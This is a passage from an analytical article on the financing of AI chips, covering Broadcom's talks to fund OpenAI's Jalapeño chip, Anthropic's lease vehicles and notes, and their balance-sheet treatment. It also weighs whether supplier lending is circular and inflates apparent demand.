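OpenAI didn't like the arrangement either. Sachin Katti, the OpenAI manager who wrote the memo, called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive", according to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*. Presumably Microsoft would have wanted a profit on the rent. Katti told colleagues the arrangement would apply only to the first chip.

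The headline of that article goes further than the report, because the dispute was over financing and the engineering continued. Broadcom delivered sample chips in time for the June unveiling, seven weeks later. There, Hock Tan named Microsoft as a partner for deploying the chips, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reported that Microsoft was "expected" to buy 40% of them, but neither statement amounts to a signed purchase.

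### The talks on more than $50 billion

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 7, 2026, that Broadcom had spent recent weeks trying to arrange more than $50 billion for OpenAI's chips and had approached lenders including Apollo and Blackstone. The amount could still change, and the money could pay for several gigawatts of chips, according to Scott's (2026) summary of the report.

$50 billion would buy about 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the price of Anthropic's June deal, but about 3.6 gigawatts at the $18 billion reported for OpenAI's first 1.3 gigawatts. The difference is probably because OpenAI's figures cover only chip production, while the vehicle for Anthropic buys complete racks with networking equipment. Jalapeño may also cost less than a TPU per watt. If the $50 billion covers only the chips, the rest of the racks will need separate funding.

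The $50 billion may well include the $18 billion that Broadcom and OpenAI were discussing in May, so adding the two figures could count the $18 billion twice. According to now財經, the project is called Nexus internally and covers several custom chips. A deal for several gigawatts could therefore pay for Jalapeño and at least one later chip.

Separately from the chip financing, OpenAI has been selling shares. By November 6, it had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). OpenAI never has to repay shareholders, who own part of the company, while chip lenders expect repayment with interest on a schedule. The $11 billion would not have covered even the first phase of chips, and OpenAI has many other uses for cash.

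### November and December

The Journal's source on the timing thought the financing could close before the end of 2026, but by early December none of the companies appears to have announced a deal. SpaceX, which was seeking about $40 billion for Nvidia chips in the same week of October, has moved faster. On December 4 it filed final terms for a lease of up to $51.3 billion with a company that Apollo manages, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Apollo was therefore still willing to finance chips on this scale, at least for SpaceX, which all three major rating agencies rate as investment grade.

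OpenAI is in talks to put about 300 megawatts of its Jalapeño chips in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, owns most of SB Energy. The data centre site is near Austin, Texas, and the companies are also discussing other locations for the chips.

SB Energy wants to borrow billions of dollars to build the data centre, and lenders have discussed interest rates in the high teens, more than twice the 8.5% on the unsupported part of Anthropic's June financing. *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Broadcom had considered supporting the project's credit, but that its current role is unclear. SB Energy would owe the construction debt and OpenAI would pay rent, according to 财联社's *OpenAI计划打造定制芯片数据中心 已与软银旗下SB Energy开始洽谈*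 (2026).

The loan is for a building that does not exist yet, so its high rate doesn't necessarily reflect doubts about Jalapeño. Lenders have to consider whether SB Energy will finish the building on time and whether OpenAI will pay the rent. The chip may still have some effect, because if SB Energy designs the building around Jalapeño, as OpenAI wanted Microsoft to do, it may be harder to rent to anyone else.

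The chips will also arrive later than the October 2025 announcement suggested. OpenAI expected a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, and large shipments are now due only in late 2027. Lenders may see little reason to hurry, since most of the chips they would finance will not exist for about a year. OpenAI has more reason to want an early agreement, because Broadcom has to reserve factory capacity long before delivery.

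### Compared with Anthropic's arrangements

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | Two vehicles that buy chips; Anthropic itself if it issues notes to Broadcom | Not public |
| Chip | TPU; the family covers training and inference | Jalapeño, for inference, and probably later chips |
| Possible buyers of used chips | Google, and companies that already use TPUs | Microsoft, if it adopts the chip; otherwise companies new to it |
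| Broadcom's support for lenders | Up to $29 billion for the first vehicle; up to 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount for the second | Under consideration, none announced |
| Direct credit from Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in convertible notes | Discussed in May for the first phase; no agreement announced |

A special-purpose vehicle is the most likely borrower for OpenAI's chips too. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone set up their June platform to serve both labs, and lenders now know how such a vehicle works. But nobody has reported the financing's structure, and SB Energy's plans show that other companies may also borrow against OpenAI's rent payments.

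The financing Broadcom discussed with OpenAI in May would have been closer to Anthropic's notes than to the vehicles, because Broadcom would have used its own money and waited for OpenAI to pay. By October, Broadcom was seeking the money from others, as it had already done for Anthropic. It is considering residual value guarantees for both labs, so OpenAI could get Broadcom's support without a loan from the company.

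OpenAI would also be a different kind of tenant from Anthropic. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November and now publishes its accounts. OpenAI is still private and is on track to use up about $45 billion of cash this year, according to The Information's reporting in Faisal. SoftBank reportedly had to cut a planned loan backed by OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders could not reliably value OpenAI.

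### Is Jalapeño poorer collateral than a TPU?

Chips built for one lab seem like poor collateral, because if OpenAI stopped paying, its lenders would have to sell them or rent them to someone else.

The main problem is that Jalapeño chips would be hard to resell if OpenAI stopped paying for them, because OpenAI is the customer most likely to want them. If Anthropic stopped paying for TPUs, the vehicle could offer them to Google, which designed them and already has the software and staff to run them, although Google could insist on a low price. A seller of Jalapeño chips would have to find a buyer willing to adapt its software to a chip that has no large user besides OpenAI and can be used only for inference.

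How much this matters depends on why OpenAI stopped paying. In an industry-wide AI slump, Google might already have too many TPUs, and both TPUs and OpenAI's chips would sell badly. If OpenAI failed because Google or Anthropic had taken its customers, those companies would need more chips. They would pay well for TPUs but much less for OpenAI's chips, which their models had never run on.

The problem could get worse as the chips age. OpenAI told Axios in August that it was well into developing a second-generation chip and had begun planning a third. If the second is much better, even OpenAI may have little use for the first by the time a lender needs to sell it. TPUs also lose value as Google releases new ones, but companies that already use the older chips can keep running older AI models on them.

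Broadcom's behaviour in May fits this view. It would not finance the first phase without a second buyer, and the reports on Anthropic's TPUs mention no similar condition. But Broadcom may have been worried about OpenAI's finances rather than the chip. According to Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag*, a person involved in the talks said a commitment from Microsoft would give Broadcom confidence that it would get its money back, which is consistent with either worry.

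The other side has a good case, starting with the chip's performance. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, ran their own benchmarks on it in OpenAI's labs and rated it better than Nvidia's Blackwell. In June, Tan had rated it level with Blackwell and Google's TPUs, according to Fortune (2026), though he had a commercial interest in the chip. AI companies run inference constantly to serve their customers, so a chip that does it cheaply should interest other companies even if they have to rewrite some software.

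The chips might also never need a new user, even if OpenAI went bankrupt. Someone would probably keep ChatGPT running, because it has hundreds of millions of users. That operator would need chips immediately, and the Jalapeño systems would already be installed and running OpenAI's models, so the vehicle could charge rent to leave them there. By this argument, a chip that suits one lab's models very well is safer collateral than its narrow resale market suggests, as long as the lab's products survive.

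Recent loans suggest that lenders care more about who rents the chips than about who might buy them. The cloud company CoreWeave pays about 7% on a loan secured on equipment that serves Meta, a stronger customer than those behind its other recent equipment loans. CoreWeave gave no general guarantee for that loan. It did guarantee the others, yet it pays 9% to 11% on them, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

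Wirz (2025), in *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street*, reported that Apollo was offering investors 10.5% on the debt of a vehicle that bought Nvidia chips for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, even though Nvidia's chips have the widest resale market. Seven months later, lenders accepted 8.5% on debt for Anthropic's TPUs that did not have Broadcom's support. The deals differ in date, size and customer, so they can't show how much a wide resale market is worth, but it evidently did not outweigh all the other factors.

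These lenders also plan to be repaid before the chips' resale value matters, provided the customer keeps paying. SpaceX will pay 15% of the cost of each batch of equipment upfront and the rest over 4.75 years. CoreWeave's recent guaranteed loans run for about four and a half years, and it expects its equipment to last six.

Jalapeño is still probably the poorer collateral. Strong customers can make up for a weak resale market, but OpenAI is losing enough cash that lenders have to take the risk of default seriously. They would then be relying on someone to keep ChatGPT running, which is less certain protection than a second company that already uses the chip. Microsoft could make the chips better collateral by buying its 40%, because it would then have the staff and software to take more of them.

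Broadcom would bear much of the difference if it supported the debt on the same terms as Anthropic's October deal. Suppose a vehicle leased $50 billion of chips to OpenAI, which paid rent for two years and then stopped. About $32 billion of the lease amount would remain, and Broadcom would be responsible for up to $23 billion. It would pay $7 billion if the used chips sold for $16 billion, and $17 billion if they sold for $6 billion. The senior lenders would get their $23 billion either way, so they could focus more on Broadcom's finances than on the market for used Jalapeño chips. The junior lenders would get something from a sale only if it brought in more than $23 billion, so they would have good reason to charge more than they did for TPUs.

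## What appears on whose balance sheet

Broadcom supports tens of billions of dollars of debt that it does not count as its own, and Anthropic has promised to pay far more rent than its balance sheet shows. People often call both obligations "off-balance-sheet", meaning that the company does not record them as debt on its balance sheet. US companies have to disclose many such obligations in the notes to their accounts, but a reader who checks only total debt will miss them.

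The label covers three separate accounting questions:

- **Consolidation:** does any company have to add the special-purpose vehicle's chips and debt to its own accounts?
- **The lease:** how does Anthropic, which rents the chips, record the rent it has promised?
- **The guarantee:** how does Broadcom record its promise to the vehicle's lenders?

US accounting has a different rule for each, so a vehicle's debt can stay out of Anthropic's accounts while Anthropic's rent goes into them.

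### Who consolidates the vehicle

A company normally consolidates any business in which it holds most of the votes. Votes matter little in a vehicle like Anthropic's, because contracts settle most decisions in advance and the owner supplies almost none of the money. Enron used such vehicles to keep debt out of its accounts before it collapsed in 2001, and US rules now include a separate test for them.

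The test applies when a vehicle has too little equity to finance itself without other support. Under the rules, equity below 10% of the vehicle's assets is presumed to be too little, and the June vehicle has just over 2%. According to capefearadvisors, a company must then consolidate the vehicle if the company both directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic performance and must bear significant losses or has a right to significant benefits.

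Anthropic probably fails the second condition. It decides what to run on the racks, but no published account of the deal mentions Anthropic owning equity in the vehicle or guaranteeing the racks' value after the lease. An option to buy them cheaply when the lease ends could change that.

Whether Broadcom should consolidate the vehicle is a closer question. Its potential loss of up to $29 billion is clearly significant, but its known powers over the vehicle start only if Anthropic defaults. It could then take over the lease, which would give it a lot of influence over what happens to the racks. Broadcom seems to have concluded that this isn't enough for consolidation, because its June report gives a maximum exposure under a backstop. Consolidation would put all $34.5 billion of the vehicle's debt on Broadcom's balance sheet.

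Apollo is the company most likely to consolidate the vehicle, through Atlas SP. Atlas effectively owns the vehicle, so it takes the first losses and keeps any value left over. If Apollo does consolidate the vehicle, the A2 notes that its insurer Athene bought would drop out of the group's total debt, because loans between companies in the same group cancel out. The contracts may also divide power so finely that no company meets both conditions. The debt would then appear only in the vehicle's own accounts, which it doesn't have to publish.

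### How Anthropic records its leases

US rules require a company to record nearly every lease longer than a year on its balance sheet, starting on the day it can use the equipment. Park writes that the vehicles have put Anthropic's hardware "entirely off its corporate balance sheet", which is wrong for any racks that Anthropic has started to use.

On that day it records a liability for the rent it still owes and an asset for the right to use the equipment. Both start at the present value of the payments, which is less than their total because money due later is worth less than money due today. The bakery in the earlier example has promised $130 for an oven worth $100. At an interest rate of about 9.4%, its five payments have a present value of $100, so it records a $100 liability and a $100 asset. The other $30 is interest, which it records year by year.

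By the same method, Anthropic's $125.2 billion lease would produce a liability of about $107 billion at a 6% interest rate, or $100 billion at 9%, if all the chips arrived on one day. But they will arrive gradually, and a lease appears only in the notes until the equipment arrives. The table shows how the rent would move onto the balance sheet at a 6% rate if the chips came in four equal quarterly batches.

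| Batches delivered | Liability on Anthropic's balance sheet | Rent that appears only in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $125.2 billion |
| One | $27 billion | $93.9 billion |
| Two | $53 billion | $62.6 billion |
| Three | $77 billion | $31.3 billion |
| Four | $100 billion | $0 |

Anthropic's balance sheet before the first delivery would support Park's claim, but nine months later it would show about $100 billion of lease liabilities. Epoch AI reports that the racks in the June vehicle have already begun to arrive, so Anthropic should already be recording lease liabilities for some of them. If lenders have paid out $24 billion by summer 2027, Anthropic's liability for those racks should be somewhat above $20 billion.

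Anthropic has to record the cost of its right to use a rack as that right expires over the lease, so Park's further claim that leasing frees Anthropic from "the drag of hardware depreciation" is also misleading.

Whether the liability counts as debt depends on the type of lease. If a lease covers most of the equipment's useful life, or the rent covers nearly all of the equipment's value, US rules treat it as a finance lease, which is much like buying the equipment with a loan. Otherwise it is an operating lease, and the company keeps the liability separate from its debt. Anthropic's chip leases look like finance leases. CoreWeave expects similar equipment to last six years, so a five-year lease would cover 83% of its useful life, above the 75% that companies commonly use as the cutoff for "most". The rent must also cover almost the full price of the racks for the June vehicle to repay its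 lenders.

If a cloud contract lets Google choose which machines serve Anthropic and swap them as it likes, Anthropic is buying a service and records the cost only as it receives the service. So leasing a TPU through Broadcom puts a large liability on Anthropic's balance sheet on the first day, while a minimum commitment to use the same chip through Google Cloud can stay in the notes to its financial statements for years. Some cloud contracts reserve particular machines for one customer, and Anthropic has to treat those as leases.

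### What Anthropic's prospectus records

The biggest figure in the November amendment, $895.4 billion, combines leases with purchase commitments. Some of it will become lease liabilities when equipment and buildings are ready, some will remain ordinary bills for services, and some may never have to be paid. About $213.8 billion relates to contracts that Anthropic or a supplier can end, or that begin only if certain conditions are met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). SpaceXAI's contract probably accounts for much of that amount. The remaining $681.6 billion is more firmly committed.

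AdValorem reports that Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the $895.4 billion by the end of 2030. After the $69.8 billion due in the first year, the average for the rest of that period is more than $110 billion a year.

By June 30, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. This figure, which covers buildings as well as chips, is the best measure of the rent still missing from its balance sheet. Investors have to find that rent in the notes until the equipment arrives. After that, a company can't use an estimate of its own success to keep the rent off the balance sheet.

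None of the $42 billion from Broadcom was on Anthropic's balance sheet at the end of September. Amazon held all the notes Anthropic had outstanding then, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which cites the prospectus Anthropic amended on November 10. Anthropic had not yet used its right to issue notes under the Broadcom agreement, so the agreement had created no debt.

### When rent turns into notes

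If Anthropic pays $2.1 billion of a quarterly fee with a note once the chips are running, its lease liability falls by $2.1 billion and its debt rises by the same amount. Its total liabilities do not change, and the only new obligation is the interest on the note. Adding the full $42 billion of notes to the full $125.2 billion of rent would therefore count up to $42 billion twice.

The amount on the balance sheet could still change greatly from $2.1 billion, because the notes can turn into shares. For example, Anthropic recorded Amazon's notes at $130.5 billion on September 30, though they are apparently the $6.2 billion of older loans waiting to convert. Anthropic carries them at fair value, roughly what an investor would pay for them, and the shares they convert into had risen sharply in value. The increase in the notes' value produced a $94.3 billion noncash charge in the first nine months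 of 2026.

Amazon valued the same notes at $146.2 billion on the same day. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the two companies measure from different positions, since Anthropic's figure also reflects its own credit risk, but nothing in the filings explains a gap as large as $15.7 billion.

Broadcom's notes would probably fluctuate less in value, because Anthropic would issue them when its shares were already worth a lot. If a $2.1 billion note could convert at the IPO price of $83, it would be worth at least $3.0 billion with the shares at $118.855. Anthropic would record a liability of about that much if it used fair value for this note too, or $2.1 billion plus interest if it recorded the amount owed.

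The note is an asset on Broadcom's balance sheet. Broadcom would have to write it down if it stopped expecting Anthropic to pay in full. It could remove the note from its balance sheet by selling it to a financing partner, provided it kept none of the risk. Broadcom already does this on a small scale with ordinary customer bills. It sold $2.35 billion of them to banks and other institutions in the six months to May 3, and the buyers have no claim on Broadcom if a customer fails to pay. A buyer of Anthropic's notes might want more protection, and Broadcom would then have another guarantee to disclose.

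### How Broadcom records its guarantees

When a company guarantees a debt, it must estimate the value of the guarantee and record it as a liability. That value is what someone else would charge to take on the same risk, which is usually a small fraction of the most the guarantor could have to pay. In the June deal, Broadcom could have to pay up to $29 billion, but the difference between interest rates with and without its support roughly suggests that the guarantee is worth no more than about $2.5 billion.

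That larger number goes in the notes, with no deduction for the racks' resale value. If a default became likely, Broadcom would have to estimate its loss and record it. A large part of the $29 billion could then reach the balance sheet quickly, at a time when Broadcom's other business with Anthropic was also in trouble.

Broadcom disclosed the June figure in a note on events after the end of the quarter, because its fiscal quarter ended on May 3 and the deal came on June 8. The October deal appears in the 8-K of October 27.

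Broadcom's June note does not name Anthropic, which is not unusual. Cape Fear Advisors counted 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data-centre hosts, and found only four in which each company named the other in its 2026 filings. Broadcom is one of the four because it named Anthropic in April, though it still refers to Anthropic as "our customer" in its quarterly report. Alphabet, Google's parent, calls Anthropic "a private company".

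Broadcom's purchase commitments are larger than its guarantees. On May 3, it had $128.1 billion of purchase commitments it could not cancel without penalty, mostly for inventory and almost all due in its 2027 and 2028 financial years. That is nearly twice its debt of $66.7 billion. Like Anthropic's cloud contracts, these commitments appear only in the notes to the financial statements until suppliers deliver.

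### When Broadcom can record a sale

Broadcom's revenue depends partly on who consolidates the vehicle. If Broadcom had to consolidate it, selling racks to the vehicle would be an internal transfer, and Broadcom could not record a sale. Its revenue would instead come from Anthropic's rent over five years.

Broadcom can record revenue from a sale to a vehicle it does not consolidate once the vehicle controls the racks. Signs of control include title, possession and an obligation to pay. The buyer normally also carries the risk that the equipment loses value. Here Broadcom keeps some of that risk, but a promise to make up a shortfall does not by itself prevent it from recording a sale, because the vehicle can still decide what to do with the racks.

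A promise to buy the racks back at well above their likely market value would be more serious, because Broadcom would then have to treat the deal as a lease or a loan. Its known obligation is to pay a shortfall in cash, so this problem probably does not arise.

The guarantee affects how much revenue Broadcom can record on delivery. Part of what the vehicle pays is for the guarantee, and Broadcom has to account for that part separately from the equipment. If the June estimate of up to $2.5 billion applied proportionally to other deals, the guarantee would be worth up to about 7% of the price. At 7%, Broadcom would record roughly $9.3 billion of a $10 billion rack sale when the vehicle took control of the racks, and the other $0.7 billion as Broadcom's risk under the guarantee ended.

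The table compares this with other ways of supplying the same $10 billion of racks. It leaves out Broadcom's profit on interest.

| How Broadcom supplies the racks | Revenue | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to a vehicle it does not consolidate | About $9.3 billion on delivery, the rest later | $10 billion on delivery |
| Sale to a vehicle it does consolidate | Rent over five years | The vehicle's lenders provide it on delivery, as debt on Broadcom's balance sheet |
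| Lease to Anthropic that resembles a sale | About $10 billion on delivery | Over five years, or later if Anthropic pays with notes |
| Lease to Anthropic that resembles a rental | Rent over five years | Over five years, or later if Anthropic pays with notes |

The third row matters for the $125.2 billion lease. A supplier treats a lease like a sale if it meets much the same tests that make it a finance lease for the customer, and Anthropic's five-year term probably meets them. Broadcom must also judge it probable that Anthropic will pay. If both conditions are met, Broadcom could report the revenue when the chips arrived but wait years for the cash, and notes would make the wait longer. In the first row, the cash and most of the revenue arrive together. An investor comparing Broadcom's sales with its cash flow would therefore learn more about the direct lease than about the vehicles.

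This applies if Broadcom is the seller, which fits the October deal. For the June deal, capefearadvisors describes the vehicle as paying Google. In that case Broadcom would record its revenue when it supplied Google and have to account for the guarantee as a cost of supporting that business.

### How much of this counts for Broadcom's credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. When rating a company, agencies can count its guarantees and leases as debt, even if its balance sheet does not.

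Broadcom's debt looks modest without the guarantees. In the quarter to May 3, its two business segments earned $14.9 billion before stock-based pay, the write-down of acquired assets and some other costs. At that pace, its debt equals 1.1 years of earnings. Adding the whole $29 billion from June and $43.5 billion from October would more than double the debt to $139.2 billion, or 2.3 years of earnings.

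That calculation is close to the harshest possible. Broadcom would owe the full amounts only if the racks were worthless, and its exposure to the June vehicle should be shrinking by the time the October vehicle has all its chips. Broadcom's earnings have also been growing fast. An agency could reasonably count only part of the support, depending on how likely Anthropic is to default and how much the racks would sell for.

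KBRA, a smaller rating agency, rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). KBRA relied on selected company data, and the report came out in October, before Anthropic raised more than $100 billion. The rating doesn't justify either ignoring Broadcom's guarantees or counting them in full.

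Moody's warned that Broadcom's financial risk could rise if it pursued several large financings in a short time, according to *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* (황, 2026), a Korean report on the October deal. If Broadcom next supported a $50 billion financing for OpenAI's chips at the same share as in October, about 69%, its maximum exposure would rise by roughly $34.5 billion, to a total of more than $100 billion.

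### How Meta, xAI and Oracle compare

Meta's Hyperion data centre shows how the length of a lease can matter more to a company's balance sheet than who owns the building. Meta announced in October 2025 that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% of the venture and Meta would keep 20%. Meta does not consolidate the venture. It rents the site for four years at first, with options to extend. A company has to count later years in its lease liability only if it is reasonably certain to stay. The lenders need much longer than four years to be repaid, so Meta promised a capped payment if it leaves and the site has lost too much value.

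Anthropic's five-year commitment puts more of its promised rent on its balance sheet than Meta's Hyperion arrangement does. But Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor, so both promises are in its accounts. For Anthropic's chips, the rent is in Anthropic's accounts and the guarantee is in Broadcom's.

The vehicle that bought Nvidia chips for xAI relied on equity instead of a supplier's guarantee. Reports in October 2025 put its planned size at $20 billion, with about $7.5 billion of equity, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia. The owners could lose more than a third of the total before the lenders lost anything. Nvidia would record its stake as an investment and could lose only what it put in. Broadcom put no equity into Anthropic's vehicle but could have to pay $29 billion.

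| | Anthropic's June vehicle | Hyperion | xAI's chip vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consolidates it | Probably Apollo, or nobody | Not Meta | Probably Valor, the investment firm that set it up |
| What the tenant records | Five years of rent, as racks arrive | Rent for the first four years, and for any extension it is reasonably certain to use | Five years of rent, as chips arrive |
| Who protects the lenders | Broadcom, by covering a shortfall on the racks | Meta, by a capped payment if it leaves | The owners, who lose their money first |

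Nvidia has since moved further from Broadcom's approach. In August 2026 it announced a platform with six investment firms to raise more than $500 billion of outside money, and the firms are meant to judge the chips' value themselves, 황 reports. If Nvidia gives them no guarantee, it will have none to disclose, but lenders will probably want more equity or higher interest.

Oracle was discussing financing for chip purchases with Apollo and Goldman Sachs in October 2026, according to 金融界's *AI基建融资潮再添一例！博通((AVGO.US)为OpenAI芯片项目筹划逾500亿美元融资* (2026). If Oracle borrows the money itself, the debt goes on its balance sheet at once. If it leases the chips from a vehicle, it will record the rent when they arrive. In its accounts for November 30, 2025, Oracle disclosed $248 billion of rent that it had not yet recorded because the leases, mainly for data centres, had not started.

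Deals like these have made 2026 by far the biggest year for AI borrowing. 金融界 reports that Bank of America counted $1.374 trillion of AI-related debt issued between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and September 2026, including $635.1 billion in 2026. The count covers borrowing by companies and projects as well as securities backed by pools of assets. Bloomberg's total for 2026 is lower, at more than $455 billion, even though it runs to late October, so the two must define AI-related financing differently. Neither total includes everything AI companies have promised to pay, because rent on chips that have not arrived is not debt.

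## Whether supplier lending makes demand look larger than it is

Critics of supplier lending argue that it makes demand for AI chips look stronger than it is, because Broadcom's accounts show the same chip revenue whether Anthropic earned the money from its own customers or owes it to Broadcom.

### When vendor financing becomes circular

In vendor financing, a supplier lends money or provides guarantees to help a customer pay for the supplier's goods. In circular financing, money or credit from a supplier returns to it as revenue. Taken literally, this definition covers nearly all vendor financing. For example, a carmaker that lends a buyer $30,000 for a car gets the money back the same day as payment, and few people worry about such loans.

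People don't worry when a carmaker lends to a car buyer, because the buyer repays the loan from wages that have nothing to do with the carmaker. Vendor financing becomes circular to the extent that the customer can pay only because the supplier keeps providing money or credit. One test is whether the customer could keep paying if the supplier stopped lending. The car buyer could, but a start-up that covers this year's bills with next year's loan would default.

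The table runs roughly from the least circular arrangement to the most.

| Arrangement | Who puts in money at the start | Who has to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker's loan to a buyer | The carmaker | The buyer, from wages |
| Guarantee to outside lenders | The lenders | The customer, or the supplier if the customer defaults |
| Notes accepted instead of rent | Nobody, because the supplier waits for its money | The customer, later, in cash or shares |
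| Equity stake in a customer | The supplier | Nobody |

If Broadcom guarantees a loan, outside lenders supply the cash, which is some evidence that the deal makes sense. But lenders who can rely on Broadcom for repayment have less reason to examine Anthropic closely.

How much of an equity investment returns to the supplier depends on what the customer can do with the money. An AI lab can spend it on salaries or a rival's chips, so only part may return. If the customer exists only to buy the supplier's chips, all of it returns. Nvidia put $1.9 billion into the special-purpose vehicle that bought its chips for xAI, alongside $3.5 billion of debt from Apollo, according to Futuriom's *Michael Burry Says NVIDIA Is Putting your Pension At Risk* (2026). Nvidia therefore supplied 35% of the money used to buy its own chips. Broadcom's notes could cover a similar share of Anthropic's lease, but Anthropic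 would owe Broadcom the rent with interest, while the vehicle doesn't have to pay Nvidia back.

### Where $100 of rent comes from

Suppose Anthropic owes Broadcom $100 of rent and pays a third of it with notes. Broadcom receives $67 in cash and a promise to pay $33 later.

Anthropic's revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs in the third quarter of 2026, and investors' money covered the rest. If the rent is funded in the same proportions, about $65 of the $67 comes from customers and $2 from investors. The other $33 of the $100 comes from Broadcom's credit.

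That split applies on the day the rent is due. Who ends up paying the $33 depends on what happens to the note, which would grow to $52 after five years at 9%.

| What happens to the note | Total cash Broadcom receives | Who bears the cost of the $33 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic repays it after five years | $119 | Anthropic, from later sales or new investment |
| It converts into shares | $67, plus whatever the shares sell for | Anthropic's other shareholders, who own less of the company |
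| Anthropic defaults and Broadcom recovers nothing | $67 | Broadcom's shareholders |

If Anthropic repays the note from later sales, its customers will eventually have paid the whole rent, so the revenue was real but came early. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will in effect have given away a third of the rent.

Outsiders provide all the cash for the special-purpose vehicles, but Broadcom supports about 85% of the money in the June deal and 69% in the October one. Its credit therefore backs a larger share of those purchases than the share of the lease that the notes could cover. The guarantees are also larger in dollars, at up to $72.5 billion compared with $42 billion for the notes.

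### The critics' argument

Ehsan (2026), in *Broadcom Is Lending One of Its Biggest Customers $42 Billion*, describes a circle in which Broadcom lends, Anthropic spends the loan on computing and the cash returns to Broadcom as revenue. With the notes no cash goes round, but the worry survives that correction. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The supplier's credit funds the purchase.
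2. Without that credit, the customer would buy less.
3. The revenue is therefore weaker evidence of demand than ordinary revenue.
4. Investors value it as if it were ordinary.

The last premise is about share prices. If investors already discount this revenue, Broadcom's shares could be fairly priced even if the critics are right about demand.

### Does the supplier's credit fund the purchase?

Anthropic had issued none of the notes by the time of its share offering, so they have apparently funded nothing so far. That offering and the related share sale raised $117.6 billion, enough to pay the rent in cash for years.

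Nvidia makes a more general version of this objection. In a 2025 memo responding to Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, it argued that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that AI start-ups raised most of their money elsewhere (Dubach, *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*). In August 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, answered the charge of circular financing by telling analysts that "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits" (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*).

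Most of the June lenders to Anthropic's vehicle hold a supplier's guarantee, so they are not fully independent. Suppliers also provide some of the money that start-ups raise elsewhere. For example, Broadcom and Google both bought shares alongside Anthropic's IPO.

Cash is also interchangeable, which makes the funding hard to trace. If Anthropic paid $2.1 billion of rent with a note, it would have $2.1 billion more to spend on, say, Amazon's computing. Broadcom's credit would then fund Amazon's revenue as much as its own. The premise is easiest to defend for the vehicles, where Broadcom's promise supports the purchase of particular chips.

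### Would Anthropic lease fewer chips without it?

Broadcom argues that AI labs have more demand than they can serve and lack the cash to buy chips upfront. In April, Anthropic (2026) said the new capacity would help it "serve extraordinary demand from customers worldwide". It had already limited how much customers could use its programming tool Claude Code, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks deal with Google, Broadcom for TPU capacity* (2026). A company that turns away paying customers for lack of chips has reason to lease more without a supplier's encouragement. Kress similarly describes the growth of Nvidia's largest AI customers as "limited by compute".

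This is a good reason to think there is demand for the chips, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have leased as many without the financing. Broadcom's executives come close to conceding that it would not have when they describe the financing as a way for labs to get chips they might otherwise struggle to pay for.

The interest that Broadcom's support saved in June was at most about 6% of the vehicle's total payments. Rent 6% higher would hardly deter a company that was already turning customers away. If the support led to larger orders, it probably did so by increasing the amount lenders would provide, not by lowering the rate they charged.

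Another explanation is competition with Nvidia. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was using its balance sheet on a massive scale and that "Broadcom is having to follow suit", KSL reports. On this view, Broadcom lends to stop Anthropic from leasing Nvidia's chips instead, and the loan affects which company gets the order more than how many chips the industry sells.

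That holds for one supplier at a time. If Nvidia and Broadcom both lend to keep up with each other, their customers have more total credit and can order more from both. Anthropic, for example, uses both companies' chips.

Anthropic probably needed Broadcom's help to finance its rent when the companies signed the note agreement in March and closed the first financing vehicle in June, because it was still a private company and lenders knew little about its finances. Now that it has raised more than $100 billion and published its accounts, Anthropic could probably finance much of its rent without Broadcom, though not at the same price.

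### Is the revenue weaker evidence of demand?

Most businesses sell to each other on credit, and few people dismiss their revenue for that reason. Ehsan's best argument for the loan is that it turns a possible order into a contract. Anthropic has promised to pay for five years, which is stronger evidence of demand than a forecast.

A rough calculation shows how little the credit might reduce the revenue's value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Anthropic defaults on its notes, and Broadcom would then recover 40 cents on the dollar. On the $33 note, Broadcom's expected loss is $2. The $100 of rent is then worth about $98 to Broadcom, so a critic who strikes out the whole $33 goes much too far. (Both assumptions are invented, and the calculation ignores the wait for the money.)

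But revenue that is valuable to Broadcom may still be weak evidence of AI demand. A customer that pays cash out of its own sales has already made those sales, whereas if it pays with a note, Broadcom records the revenue expecting that the sales will follow. If Broadcom extended the credit because it expected strong AI demand, citing the resulting revenue as proof of that demand counts the same expectation twice.

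The problem grows when many suppliers bet on the same customers. Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co. called AI financing a concentrated bet on two companies. The large orders that Broadcom, Nvidia, Google and Amazon can each report all depend heavily on what people pay for Claude and ChatGPT, but a reader may count them as four separate signs of demand.

Better evidence of demand is how much businesses and consumers pay the labs and whether the labs use the chips they already have. Anthropic's demand looks real on both measures, given its sales and the high prices it has paid for extra computing at short notice. Those prices are imperfect evidence, though, because other labs funded by investors and suppliers are bidding for the same computers.

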